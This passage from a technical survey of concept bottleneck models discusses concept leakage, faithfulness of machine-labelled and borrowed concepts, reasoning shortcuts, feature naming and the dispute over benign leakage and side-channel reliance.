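| Faces (CelebA) | Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Faces (CelebA) | LLaVA | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Birds (CUB) | Dataset | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Birds (CUB) | CLIP | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Birds (CUB) | Grounding DINO | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Birds (CUB) | LLaVA | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

On faces, the models with machine labels all predicted gender at least as well as the model with human labels, but their concepts matched the human labels far less closely, so task performance did not reveal the mismatch.

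The AUC values look like areas under a precision–recall curve, where random guessing gives a value close to the concept's frequency. An ordinary AUC of 0.17 would mean that the scores ranked most concepts backwards. The ordering of the models is informative either way.

The bird rows also show that a leakage score can miss a failure. The label-free CBM's concepts barely matched their names, yet its LEAK score was 0.01. The true concept labels for the birds already nearly identify the species, so the learned concepts could add little further information about species for LEAK to measure. Across all 75 trained models, concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement, which measures whether each learned score predicts only one true concept. The abstract's statement that concept accuracy and quality are not strongly correlated is therefore too broad.

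The LEAK of 0.99 for faces labelled by LLaVA may come from the prompt. Its template had a slot for the image's class, which for these photographs is the person's gender. If the prompt included the gender, LLaVA's concept labels could already encode it.

Debole and colleagues gave every model the dataset's own list of concepts. Developers often have a language model write the list instead, and some of its entries cannot be labelled correctly from a photograph. Published lists for the bird data include "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10". However, the labelling models in this study are small and old by current standards, so the results do not show the best that machine labels can achieve.

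### Leakage measured against machine labels

A leakage score computed from machine-generated labels is only as reliable as those labels. Suppose a labelling model gives tumours the four-valued "high grade" score from the earlier example, which also reveals recurrence. If researchers treat that score as the true concept, they will find that it carries a full bit of information about recurrence. A CBM that copies the score exactly will then have a concepts-task leakage (CTL) of zero, even though it would mislead a doctor as badly as before.

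This affects how to read *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Moreau and colleagues. They trained CBMs on news articles with photographs, using concepts proposed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. CLIP scored the concepts for each photograph, a text model scored them for each abstract, and the researchers treated the sum of the two scores as the true value. Concepts that the CBM detected poorly had significantly higher CTL than the rest. Concepts with high CTL also tended to have high interconcept leakage (ICL).

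The link between detection and leakage is partly built into the measures. The targets here are continuous numbers, so a model that reproduced them exactly would have no surplus by definition. Yes-or-no labels leave much more room for surplus, which is how the tumour score could leak despite perfect accuracy. The correlation also doesn't show whether poor detection causes leakage or pressure from the task causes both.

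An experiment with the label head gives better evidence about causes. Moreau and colleagues replaced the linear head with one that allows each concept's contribution to be nonlinear. The concept error fell from 0.220 to 0.107 and CTL from 0.208 to 0.145, while task accuracy hardly changed. This supports the earlier finding that an overly simple head encourages leakage.

A training penalty on CTL reduced it further, from 0.279 to 0.075 on average. That drop was expected, but ICL also fell, even though the penalty did not target it. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" separated articles about food, music and technology from one another, for no reason connected with athletics. Later the three distributions nearly merged. These results show that the scores moved closer to the machine's values. The study didn't test whether those values match what a reader understands by "athletic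 performance".

### Labels from another dataset

A post-hoc CBM starts from an already trained network. Its developers freeze the network and fit a small, usually linear layer that turns activations into concept scores. They can fit this layer on a different dataset that has concept labels, such as Broden, a collection of images with labelled textures, objects and parts.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call such a layer faithful if its parameters minimise

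average over task images of loss(concept score, true concept).

The average has to be taken over images from the actual task. A layer that is ideal for "striped" in pictures of fabric can be poor for "striped" on birds, because the same pattern produces different activations in the two settings.

The definition requires only the best scores the layer can produce. If the frozen network has discarded all information about colour, the best possible score for "red" is the same number for every image, and a layer that outputs this number counts as faithful even though the concept is useless.

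The researchers tested the definition on synthetic pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which they knew every concept. They fitted concept layers on different data and then tried two label heads, one trained on the learned scores and one that applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes.

| Data for fitting the concept layer | Concept accuracy on the task | Task accuracy, trained head | Task accuracy, correct rule |
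|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all sharing the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
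| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained head was almost perfectly accurate in every row, so none of the failures showed in its accuracy. The layer fitted on abstract patterns was 98% accurate on those patterns, but accuracy fell to 21% when the head had to use the concepts according to their intended meanings.

Concept accuracy does not always match how well the correct rule performs. With Grounding DINO's labels, concept accuracy was 0.85, but the correct rule did little better than guessing among the 36 classes. Most concepts are absent from most pictures, so a model that usually answers "absent" can score well without identifying any object. The reverse happened in the second row, perhaps because the scores ranked the options correctly but the threshold was in the wrong place.

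#### Estimating the damage without labels

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check that needs no concept labels for the task images. They train a classifier to tell the borrowed images from the task images by their activations. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the datasets is

2 × (1 − 2ε),

which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. A theorem from earlier work bounds the concept error on the task by the error on the borrowed data, plus half of this distance and some further terms. If the classifier separates the datasets perfectly, the bound is at least 1. That excludes nothing, because a score between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1.

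The distance is more useful for ranking datasets. On the synthetic data, it correlated above 0.9 with the change in concept error from one dataset to another. Between Broden and the bird photographs, the correlation was above 0.85.

The argument assumes that a concept means the same thing in both datasets and only the pictures differ. In the comparison with Broden, the researchers matched the birds' "upperparts" with "body". A bird's body includes its belly, which isn't part of its upperparts, so the meaning changed too. A check that uses only images can't detect this change.

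#### Random and systematic label errors

Machine labels for the task images avoid the change of dataset but introduce errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that, for a linear layer with a standard loss, wrong labels do no harm if

average of (machine label − true label) × activation = 0

for every concept and every activation. A labelling model that reports a boat whenever it detects water violates this condition. Its errors follow the activations for water, so the layer learns water under the name "boat".

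The researchers' claim that random errors are harmless because they cancel out is only partly right for randomly flipped labels. A flip always turns "present" into "absent" or the reverse, so the errors still depend on the concept. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it. A layer trained on these labels learns scores that are too close to 0.5 but still on the correct side of it, which would explain the concept accuracy of 0.98.

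They also suggest ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation, 0.142, followed by CLIP with 0.152 and DINOv3 with 0.155. Ranking the models by accuracy under the correct rule gives the opposite order. The Grounding DINO labels went through a different training method, which may partly explain this, but the correlation ranking is not yet a safe basis for choosing labels.

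#### Faithful concepts that leak

With the usual losses, the ideal concept score is the probability of the concept given the image. Such a score can be faithful and still leak, as in the earlier case of the blurred X-rays. A score of 0.5 for every image leaks nothing, but it is unfaithful whenever the image could have revealed the concept.

The same separation appears in the experiments. Schmalwasser and colleagues computed NICC, a leakage measure that depends on the label head as well as the concepts. It was 0.56 for the layer with perfect concepts and 0.41 for the one fitted on abstract patterns. With the correct rule as the head, NICC is zero by definition, however bad the concepts are. A leakage score therefore can't replace a faithfulness test, which checks whether "striped" means striped.

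### When the task is the only guide

Some designers provide no concept labels and rely on a known rule that connects the concepts to the task label. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) studied such models, which use a fixed logical rule to predict the label from the concepts. They define a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the intended concepts.

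Their example is a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A model that classifies pedestrians as red lights always makes the right decision. If engineers then reuse its concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may also ignore pedestrians.

A smaller case allows an exact count. Suppose the concepts are "striped" and "large", and y is true when exactly one of them holds.

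| True (striped, large) | y | Both inverted | First score copies y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The fixed rule gives the right answer for every row under all three sets of concepts. An encoder can map each true combination to either of the two combinations with the same label, so 2⁴ = 16 encoders have perfect task accuracy, and only one of them has the intended concepts. More data can't help, because the table already contains every possible case.

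If the four cases are equally common, the model that inverts both concepts has a concept accuracy of zero, but its CTL, ICL and OIS are also zero, so they do not detect the inversion. β does not detect it either. Correcting both concepts leaves task accuracy at 100%, so the intervention score is also zero. Correcting only one concept makes every prediction wrong, which would reveal the problem immediately, but a person has to know the concept's true value to correct it.

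Marconato and colleagues tested the three-concept version, in which y is true when an odd number of the concepts are true. In this version, 4⁸ = 65,536 encoders predict y perfectly. They trained 30 nearly perfect models with each of three methods, and every model had learned a shortcut. When they forced each learned concept to depend only on its own true concept, none of the models learned a shortcut.

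That remedy is limited because a model with a separate network for each concept could still invert any two of the three. A single network shared by all three would have to invert all of them or none, and inverting all three reverses the answer. With two concepts, even a shared network could invert both.

Training on extra tasks can also narrow the possible meanings of a model's concepts. In an experiment with a few pairs of handwritten digits, models that learned only to add them had a concept F1 of about zero. Models that learned only to multiply reached between 38% and 78%, and those that learned both reached at least 98%. On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, a model without concept labels had a concept F1 of 39%. Concept labels raised this to 61%, while the F1 for driving decisions fell from 71% to 68%.

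#### When the label head is learned too

An ordinary CBM also has to learn its head, which allows more shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues analyse this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. If the task is to say whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, there are 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned head.

They count a model as having the intended meaning if each learned concept corresponds to one true concept, even if the concepts are reordered or inverted, as long as the head undoes these changes. By this standard, a model that inverts both "striped" and "large" is acceptable, whereas Marconato and colleagues would call it a shortcut. The difference matters because a reader would still see "striped" next to a plain animal until someone corrected the name.

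Their main theorem gives conditions under which the task fixes the meaning in this looser sense. The input must determine the true concepts, and the true concepts must determine the label. Uncertainty about the concepts must not make the head more confident. If these conditions hold and no shortcut exists among encoders and heads that give definite answers, every model that fits the data perfectly has concepts with the intended meaning.

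Adding two digits meets the requirement when one network reads both. If the network treated 3 and 7 as the same digit, it would give the same answer for two 3s and two 7s, but the sums are 6 and 14. On this task, a CBM without concept labels learned the digits with an F1 of 0.99. When the task was only to predict whether the sum was odd, its task F1 was still 0.90, but its concept F1 was 0.09. The network can merge all the odd digits into one concept and all the even digits into another and still answer correctly every time.

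Where the theorem applies, very few labels can resolve the remaining ambiguity. For two yes-or-no concepts, two labelled images are enough. An image in which both concepts are absent shows which scores are inverted, and an image in which only one is present shows which score belongs to which concept. This method cannot identify the digits in the parity task, because the learned concepts have merged them.

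But concept labels alone don't fix the head. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM to tell whether the sum of two digits was odd, without showing it any pair with an even digit before an odd one. On those pairs, its F1 was 0.01 without concept labels and 0.40 with labels for every concept. It reached 0.97 only when they also trained the head to give the correct answers for true concepts.

### Naming features that a network has discovered

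SAE features do not come with names. Discover-then-Name, one of the methods Debole and colleagues describe, uses CLIP to find a text that matches each feature. The name is a hypothesis about when the feature is active.

One way to test such a hypothesis is to predict from the description alone which inputs activate the feature, then compare the predictions with its real activity. The choice of score matters a lot. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 images, and those 100 are exactly the images that show zebras.

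| Description | Images it fits | Active images it covers | Fitting images that are active | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Zebra" | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| "Animal" | 2,000 | 100% | 5% | 81% | 0.10 |
| "Zebra drinking" | 20 | 20% | 100% | 99.2% | 0.33 |
| "Unicorn" | 0 | 0% | – | 99% | 0 |

Coverage can't distinguish "zebra" from "animal", and the share of fitting images that are active can't distinguish "zebra" from "zebra drinking". Accuracy is even worse, scoring "unicorn" far above "animal" because the feature is inactive on almost every image and "unicorn" fits almost none. Only F1, which combines the two shares, scores the right description, "zebra", clearly above the others.

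A sanity check can expose these weaknesses without any knowledge of the feature's true meaning. The tester deliberately damages the labels of a description that scores well and sees whether the score drops. If the tester deletes half of the "zebra" labels at random, the share of labelled images that activate the feature stays at 100%. If the tester instead adds 100 false "zebra" labels, coverage stays at 100%. Accuracy falls only to 99.5% in the first case and 99% in the second, while F1 falls to 0.67 in both.

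Looking only at the images that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading. If they all show zebras, the descriptions "zebra" and "animal" fit them equally well. A reader also needs images that fit the description being tested but don't activate the feature.

Even a good score depends on the person or model that decides which images fit. If CLIP both names the feature and labels the test images, it could confuse zebras with striped fabric in both steps, which would raise the score. If every zebra in the set stands on grass, the test also can't separate "zebra" from "zebra on grass". Adding altered images, like the birds with one changed attribute, could make that distinction testable.

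### When people disagree

Asking people directly removes the machine's errors and works well when the concept is clear, as it was for Bader and colleagues' altered birds. The original bird annotations are harder to interpret. Only one person labelled each photograph, so nobody can tell how much of the mismatch between the annotations and the species labels is carelessness and how much is real disagreement about what counts as, say, a "buff" belly.

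There may be no single correct way to label some concepts, such as "attractive", "young" and "big nose" in the CelebA list. Moreau and colleagues base their idea of a concept on prototype theory, a view from psychology that things belong to a category by degrees, so that a toucan is more of a bird than a penguin. A yes-or-no label needs a cutoff, and people may choose different ones.

Suppose six out of ten people would say that a certain face has a big nose. If the dataset records the answer of one person chosen at random, the ideal score is 0.6, and no model can match the label more than 60% of the time on such faces. If the dataset records the majority's answer, the ideal score is 1. A score of 0.6 is therefore faithful only to the first kind of label. Similarly, a CBM trained on machine labels may disagree with human labels because the machine used a different threshold for the concept,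 and low concept accuracy doesn't show whether the cause is a different threshold or an error.

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) argues that disentangling concepts is not enough to make them interpretable, because they must also support communication with a particular human observer. On this view, a concept can keep its meaning for one observer and lose it for another.

Averaging over readers can produce a meaning that nobody holds. Suppose half of a hospital's radiologists count very small bone spurs as spurs and the other half don't. A model trained on labels from both groups learns to score every very small spur at 0.5. Each radiologist would take that score as doubt about what the X-ray shows, when the image is clear and the radiologists only disagree about what counts as a spur. Comparing the scores with each group's labels separately would reveal the disagreement,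 but combining the labels by majority vote before testing would remove it.

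## Is extra information in a concept always harmful?

Most researchers who measure leakage treat it as a fault to be removed, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage does no harm and that accurate models often can't do without it. The two sides mostly agree on what leakage is. Both would say that a learned "striped" score leaks if it reveals more than the true concept does about another concept, such as "large", or about the task label.

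### The case against leakage

One objection to extra information in a concept is that the explanation no longer shows what drove the prediction. In the cancer example from Parisini and colleagues, tumour grade and stage are correlated, so a learned "grade" score can easily pick up information about stage. But the two have separate clinical definitions, and doctors need both to plan treatment. A doctor who sees a high "grade" score from a leaking model can't tell whether it reflects abnormal cells or signs of spread.

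Corrections also become unpredictable, because the person making one doesn't know what other information it erases. In the earlier tumour example, confirming the true grade turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Extra information can also be a safety concern because it may come from a shortcut, such as a background that happened to accompany one label in the training images. A model that relies on it can fail where the shortcut doesn't hold or treat groups of people unfairly, and its concept scores don't show the problem.

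### Leakage in concept embedding models

Parisini and colleagues most harshly criticize concept embedding models (CEMs), which pass the label head a vector for each concept. If each vector represented only its own concept, a concept's vectors across images would form two clusters, one for "present" and one for "absent". The researchers trained CEMs on three synthetic datasets with various settings. In every case, the vectors formed a finer structure that followed the task label. They also clustered by the values of other concepts, even though the researchers had chosen datasets whose concepts had little or no relation to one another.

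Giving the concept labels more weight reduced leakage in the predicted probabilities, but it also makes the vectors more informative about other concepts. People read the probabilities, while the head uses the vectors, so a CEM can appear to leak less even though its predictions depend on vectors that mix in more information about other concepts.

Training with random corrections can add another kind of leakage. A correction selects the "present" or the "absent" vector, and during training it always selects the one that matches the true label. The encoder can therefore learn to put more information about the task into the matching vector. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. Their score for it amounts to the following sum, with each term expressed as a share of the total uncertainty about the task label:

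(for images with the concept) information in "present" − information in "absent"
+ (for images without it) information in "absent" − information in "present".

Suppose that for birds with black wings, the "present" vector supplies 60% of the information about the species and the "absent" vector 50%, and that these percentages are swapped for other birds. The score is then 0.2. Correcting "black wing" to "present" would improve the prediction partly because the head receives a better description of that particular bird, regardless of what black wings imply about a species.

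The researchers found alignment leakage on TabularToy and the bird photographs, and it was stronger with more concept supervision and more frequent corrections. They did not find it on the other three datasets, so it can't be the general reason why CEMs respond well to corrections. The score also averages over all images, but a correction matters most on images where the model has misjudged the concept. It is not known whether the matching vector is more informative on those images too.

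The first version of the paper stated that CEMs "generally fail to be interpretable", whatever their settings. The final version, from 2026, concludes only that they may be ill-suited to high-risk applications. The evidence fits the weaker claim better, because the experiments measured what the vectors contain, not whether people can use the explanations. The researchers also could not subtract what the true concepts legitimately reveal, because estimates for vectors are not comparable with those for single numbers.

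### The case for tolerating it

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from the fact that real concept sets are rarely complete, because labelling concepts is expensive and no one can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for "scales" must either lose accuracy or get that information some other way.

Parisini and colleagues accept this premise but draw a different conclusion. If the concept set is incomplete and no more concepts are available, they advise developers to treat the dataset as unsuitable for a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this advice would rule out most realistic tasks. On this view, a partial explanation is still useful, and experts often explain their own judgements only partially.

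Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that incomplete concepts limit every model's explanations, because they can't fully explain a model's predictions even without leakage. But this limit applies to explaining the correct labels, not the predictions. If a head uses only three clean scores, those scores fully account for what the model predicted, including its mistakes. A reader can see that the model classified a lizard as a mammal because the scores indicated four legs and a tail. A leaky model may classify the lizard correctly, but its scores wouldn't show the reader why.

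### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's proposal is to keep the extra information and separate it from the concept. Each learned concept is split into a concept part, which a correction changes, and a residual part r, which a correction leaves alone. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions, where x is the input, y the task label and c the true concepts:

- **Sufficiency:** I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). The residual parts hold everything in the input that matters for the task and that the true concepts lack.
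- **Localisation:** the concept part adds as much information about y, given the rest of the model's representation, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts.

Suppose four equally common species differ in wing colour and beak length, and only wing colour is a named concept. The wing score is always right. Wing colour and beak length each provide one bit of information about the species, so each condition requires one bit.

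| Residual part holds | Information it adds to the true concept | Information the wing score adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Beak length | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The species | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Only the model that stores beak length meets both conditions. The model that stores the species is just as accurate, but its head need not use the wing score, so correcting that score may change nothing.

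By this definition, useful leakage inside a single concept score is never benign, because a correction overwrites the whole score, including the leaked information. This is why the tumour model failed. The dispute is therefore mainly about models in which extra information survives a correction, such as CEMs and models with a side channel (a set of unnamed activations that the head receives alongside the concept scores).

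However, the localisation condition can rule out an ideal model. Suppose a cancer returns only if it is both high-grade and has spread, that each is true of half the patients independently, and that only grade is a named concept. A model that stores grade in the concept part and spread in the residual part has separated them perfectly. But the grade score adds 0.5 bits about recurrence once spread is known, while grade alone gives only 0.31 bits. The two sides of the condition don't match, so the model fails it. The definition works best when named and missing concepts contribute to the label separately.

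### Training for correct answers under full correction

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual training loss:

total loss = usual loss + λᵢₙₜ × task loss after every concept is set to its true value.

The extra term penalises a model that gives wrong answers even when it has all the right concepts. It needs only one more pass through the label head and added about 10% to the training time of a CEM. Independent training is the extreme case in which this term alone determines how the head learns.

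A short proof connects the term to sufficiency. After a full correction, the head receives the true concepts c and the residual parts r. With the standard loss, the lowest average loss any head can reach is

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c).

Training can't change H(y | c), so minimizing the loss maximizes I(y; r | c), as sufficiency requires.

The proof doesn't establish localisation. It assumes that a correction leaves exactly the true concepts and some residual, but in the bird example, storing the species reduces the new term to zero just as storing beak length does. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training will favour beak length because neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and an encoder has less to learn if it relies on the corrected wing score. But the ordinary task loss could discourage this, since a second copy of the evidence about the wings would help whenever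 the wing score is wrong.

An experiment with an otherwise opaque network gives the hypothesis some support. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned a bird concept to each of 22 neurons near the network's output and set the neurons to the concepts' true values when computing the new term. The loss had no term for how well the neurons predicted the concepts. Correcting more of the neurons still made the network more accurate, and their uncorrected values predicted the assigned concepts with an AUC of 80.8%.

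This result also weakens the case for judging models by how they respond to corrections. The opaque network had learned to use concepts supplied by a person, but its own neurons did not reliably indicate those concepts. Concepts in the supervised models had an AUC of about 94%, so someone who read the opaque network's neurons as concept scores would be misled far more often.

### Comparing a leaky model with a clean one

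The main test used bird photographs with 22 of the usual 112 concepts. The leaky model's linear head received the 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed activations, and its training included the new term. The comparison model had no side channel and was trained independently, so it had very little leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights each head gave to each species.

| | Leaky model | Non-leaky model |
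|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Top five weights shared with the non-leaky model | 4.31 | 4.45 (between two training runs) |

The leaky model shared only 2.01 of its top five weights with the non-leaky one without the new term. The leaky model with the term was more accurate overall across the intervention curve. After several corrections, it surpassed the accuracy that the non-leaky model reached with all 22 concepts correct, so it was still using information that those concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that nothing in the usual measures suggests the leaky model is less interpretable.

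Missing concepts explain only part of the 26-point gap. Parisini and colleagues found that a head given the true values of 22 bird concepts can identify 84% of the birds, more than the leaky model does. The non-leaky head was trained on true values but tested on imperfect predictions, so concept errors must explain much of its low accuracy. A fairer comparison would use a head trained on the encoder's own predictions, rounded to yes or no.

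Missing concepts do matter, though. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*) reported that cutting the concepts from 112 to 22 lowered a jointly trained soft CBM from 71.0% to 56.5%, but a CEM only from 76.7% to 74.4%. With fewer concepts, the head has less information and fewer chances to make up for an error in one concept by using the others.

The similar concept AUC is weak evidence about leakage in this case because it covers only the 22 named scores. Those scores can be free of extra information while the 500 other activations carry it.

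The overlap in top weights doesn't show how much the prediction depends on the unnamed activations either. Suppose the five largest weights for a species are all 2 and belong to named concepts, while each of the 500 unnamed activations has a weight of 0.1. The top five would match perfectly, but the unnamed activations' weights would total 50, compared with 10 for the five concepts. Comparing weights is also unreliable because nothing fixes the scale of the unnamed activations. An activation that varies between 0 and 20 with a weight of 0.1 can change the prediction as much as a concept score that varies between 0 and 1 with a weight of 2.

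The side channel appears to account for much of the leaky model's accuracy. The leaky model was far more accurate than the other model, even though the named scores were about equally good in both. In the 2025 study, an opaque network with no concepts reached 71.4% on the same kind of task, close to the leaky model's 73.3%.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

All these results come from test images similar to the training images. But a doctor might most want to correct a model when a scan is unusual, for example because it is noisy but still readable. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this case by adding black and white specks to up to a tenth of each image's values.

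When someone corrected every concept, an ordinary soft CBM became as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because its head then received only zeros and ones, which don't depend on the noise. A CEM remained much less accurate on noisy images. Its vector still depends on the noisy image after a correction, and can be unlike any the head was trained on. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

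They propose that a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only the corrected concepts. To come closer to this, their own model, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector and adds an image-dependent one:

concept vector = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × image-dependent vector,

where p is the predicted probability of the concept. If p is 0.99, the entropy H(p) is 0.08 and the image-dependent vector keeps 92% of its strength. If p is 0.5, the entropy is one bit and that vector disappears. Noise tends to make the model less certain about its concepts, so it also tends to shut off the leaked information. A further loss term trains the head to give the right answer from the true concepts and fixed vectors alone.

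When given corrections on noisy images, MixCEM was up to about 48% more accurate than a CEM. It usually met the researchers' standard, but not on CIFAR-10, where the labels came from CLIP and were error-prone. When the concept set was incomplete, MixCEM also did better than a comparable model on a test in which species no longer appeared against the typical backgrounds they had in training.

The protection is only partial. With 22 bird concepts and 5% noise, accuracy before any corrections fell from about 74% on clean photographs for both models to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the CEM. An expert can't correct a concept that the noise has made unreadable, and a model that is confidently wrong about a strange image would still let the leaked information through.

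In the 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga calls the safety concerns legitimate but sets them aside because they are not specific to concept-based models. That is a fair reply about shortcuts, which affect neural networks in general, but not about failed corrections, because the ordinary soft CBM recovered fully and the CEM did not. The CEM failed because its extra information survived the correction, and that same persistence makes leakage useful on familiar images. Leakage can therefore be benign for one set of images and harmful for another.

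### What would settle the dispute

Despite their different conclusions, both sides agree that incomplete concepts force a choice between losing accuracy and allowing leakage, and that leakage can ruin corrections but doesn't always. Parisini and colleagues also accept that some leakage in a soft CBM may be acceptable if the model relies on it only a little, and they warn against models that rely too heavily on a side channel. Whether unnamed information is harmful therefore depends largely on how much the model relies on it.

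Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most complaints about interpretability can't be tested because no one has defined the term. But *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) shows that reliance on a side channel can be defined and measured. Debot and Marra switch the channel off by removing its dependence on the image, for example by averaging the model's output over channel values from the training images. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of predictions that stay the same when the channel is off.

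Espinosa Zarlenga did not report this score for the leaky bird model, but the published accuracies suggest an upper limit. If the model did no better than the non-leaky model with its side channel off, its accuracy would fall from 73.3% to 47.6%. At least 25.7% of its predictions would change, so its SIS could be at most 74%. The score could be much lower, since a prediction can also change from one wrong species to another.

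Debot and Marra found low scores for existing models trained only for accuracy, even on a digit-addition task whose concepts were complete. They also note that a model can respond well to corrections and still rely heavily on its side channel. Penalising this reliance during training sometimes reduced accuracy very little. One model, which predicted whether a person was young from other facial attributes, stayed at about 85% accuracy while its largest weights moved from unnamed activations to concepts such as grey hair. A model may therefore use more leaked information than the task requires.

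The SIS needs a large test set. For a score of 60% on 1,000 images, Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%. Switching off the channel can also create combinations of concepts and activations that were not in the head's training data, so some predictions may change for that reason alone.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* divides the credit for a model's performance between the concepts and the side channel. Each one's contribution is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds to the other. Using accuracy as an example, suppose a model scores 50% with the concepts alone, 70% with the side channel alone, 75% with both and almost nothing with neither. The concepts add 50 points on their own and 5 points to the side channel, so their contribution is 27.5 points, or 37% of the total. In the paper's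 experiments, randomly switching off side-channel activations during training raised the concepts' share, and models with more complete concept sets needed less switching off.

Applying either measure to models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss would directly test the central disagreement. If most predictions stayed the same without the side channel, the named concepts would explain most of what the model does, and the extra information would supplement them. If most predictions changed, the concept scores would be a poor guide to the model's reasoning, even if they were accurate and the model responded well to corrections.

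The SIS can't show that the named scores are free of extra information. The leaking tumour model, for example, would have an SIS of 100% because it has no side channel. For a model with a side channel, the same test can be run on a single patient. If turning the channel off changes the prediction, the doctor knows that the named concepts don't fully explain the original prediction.
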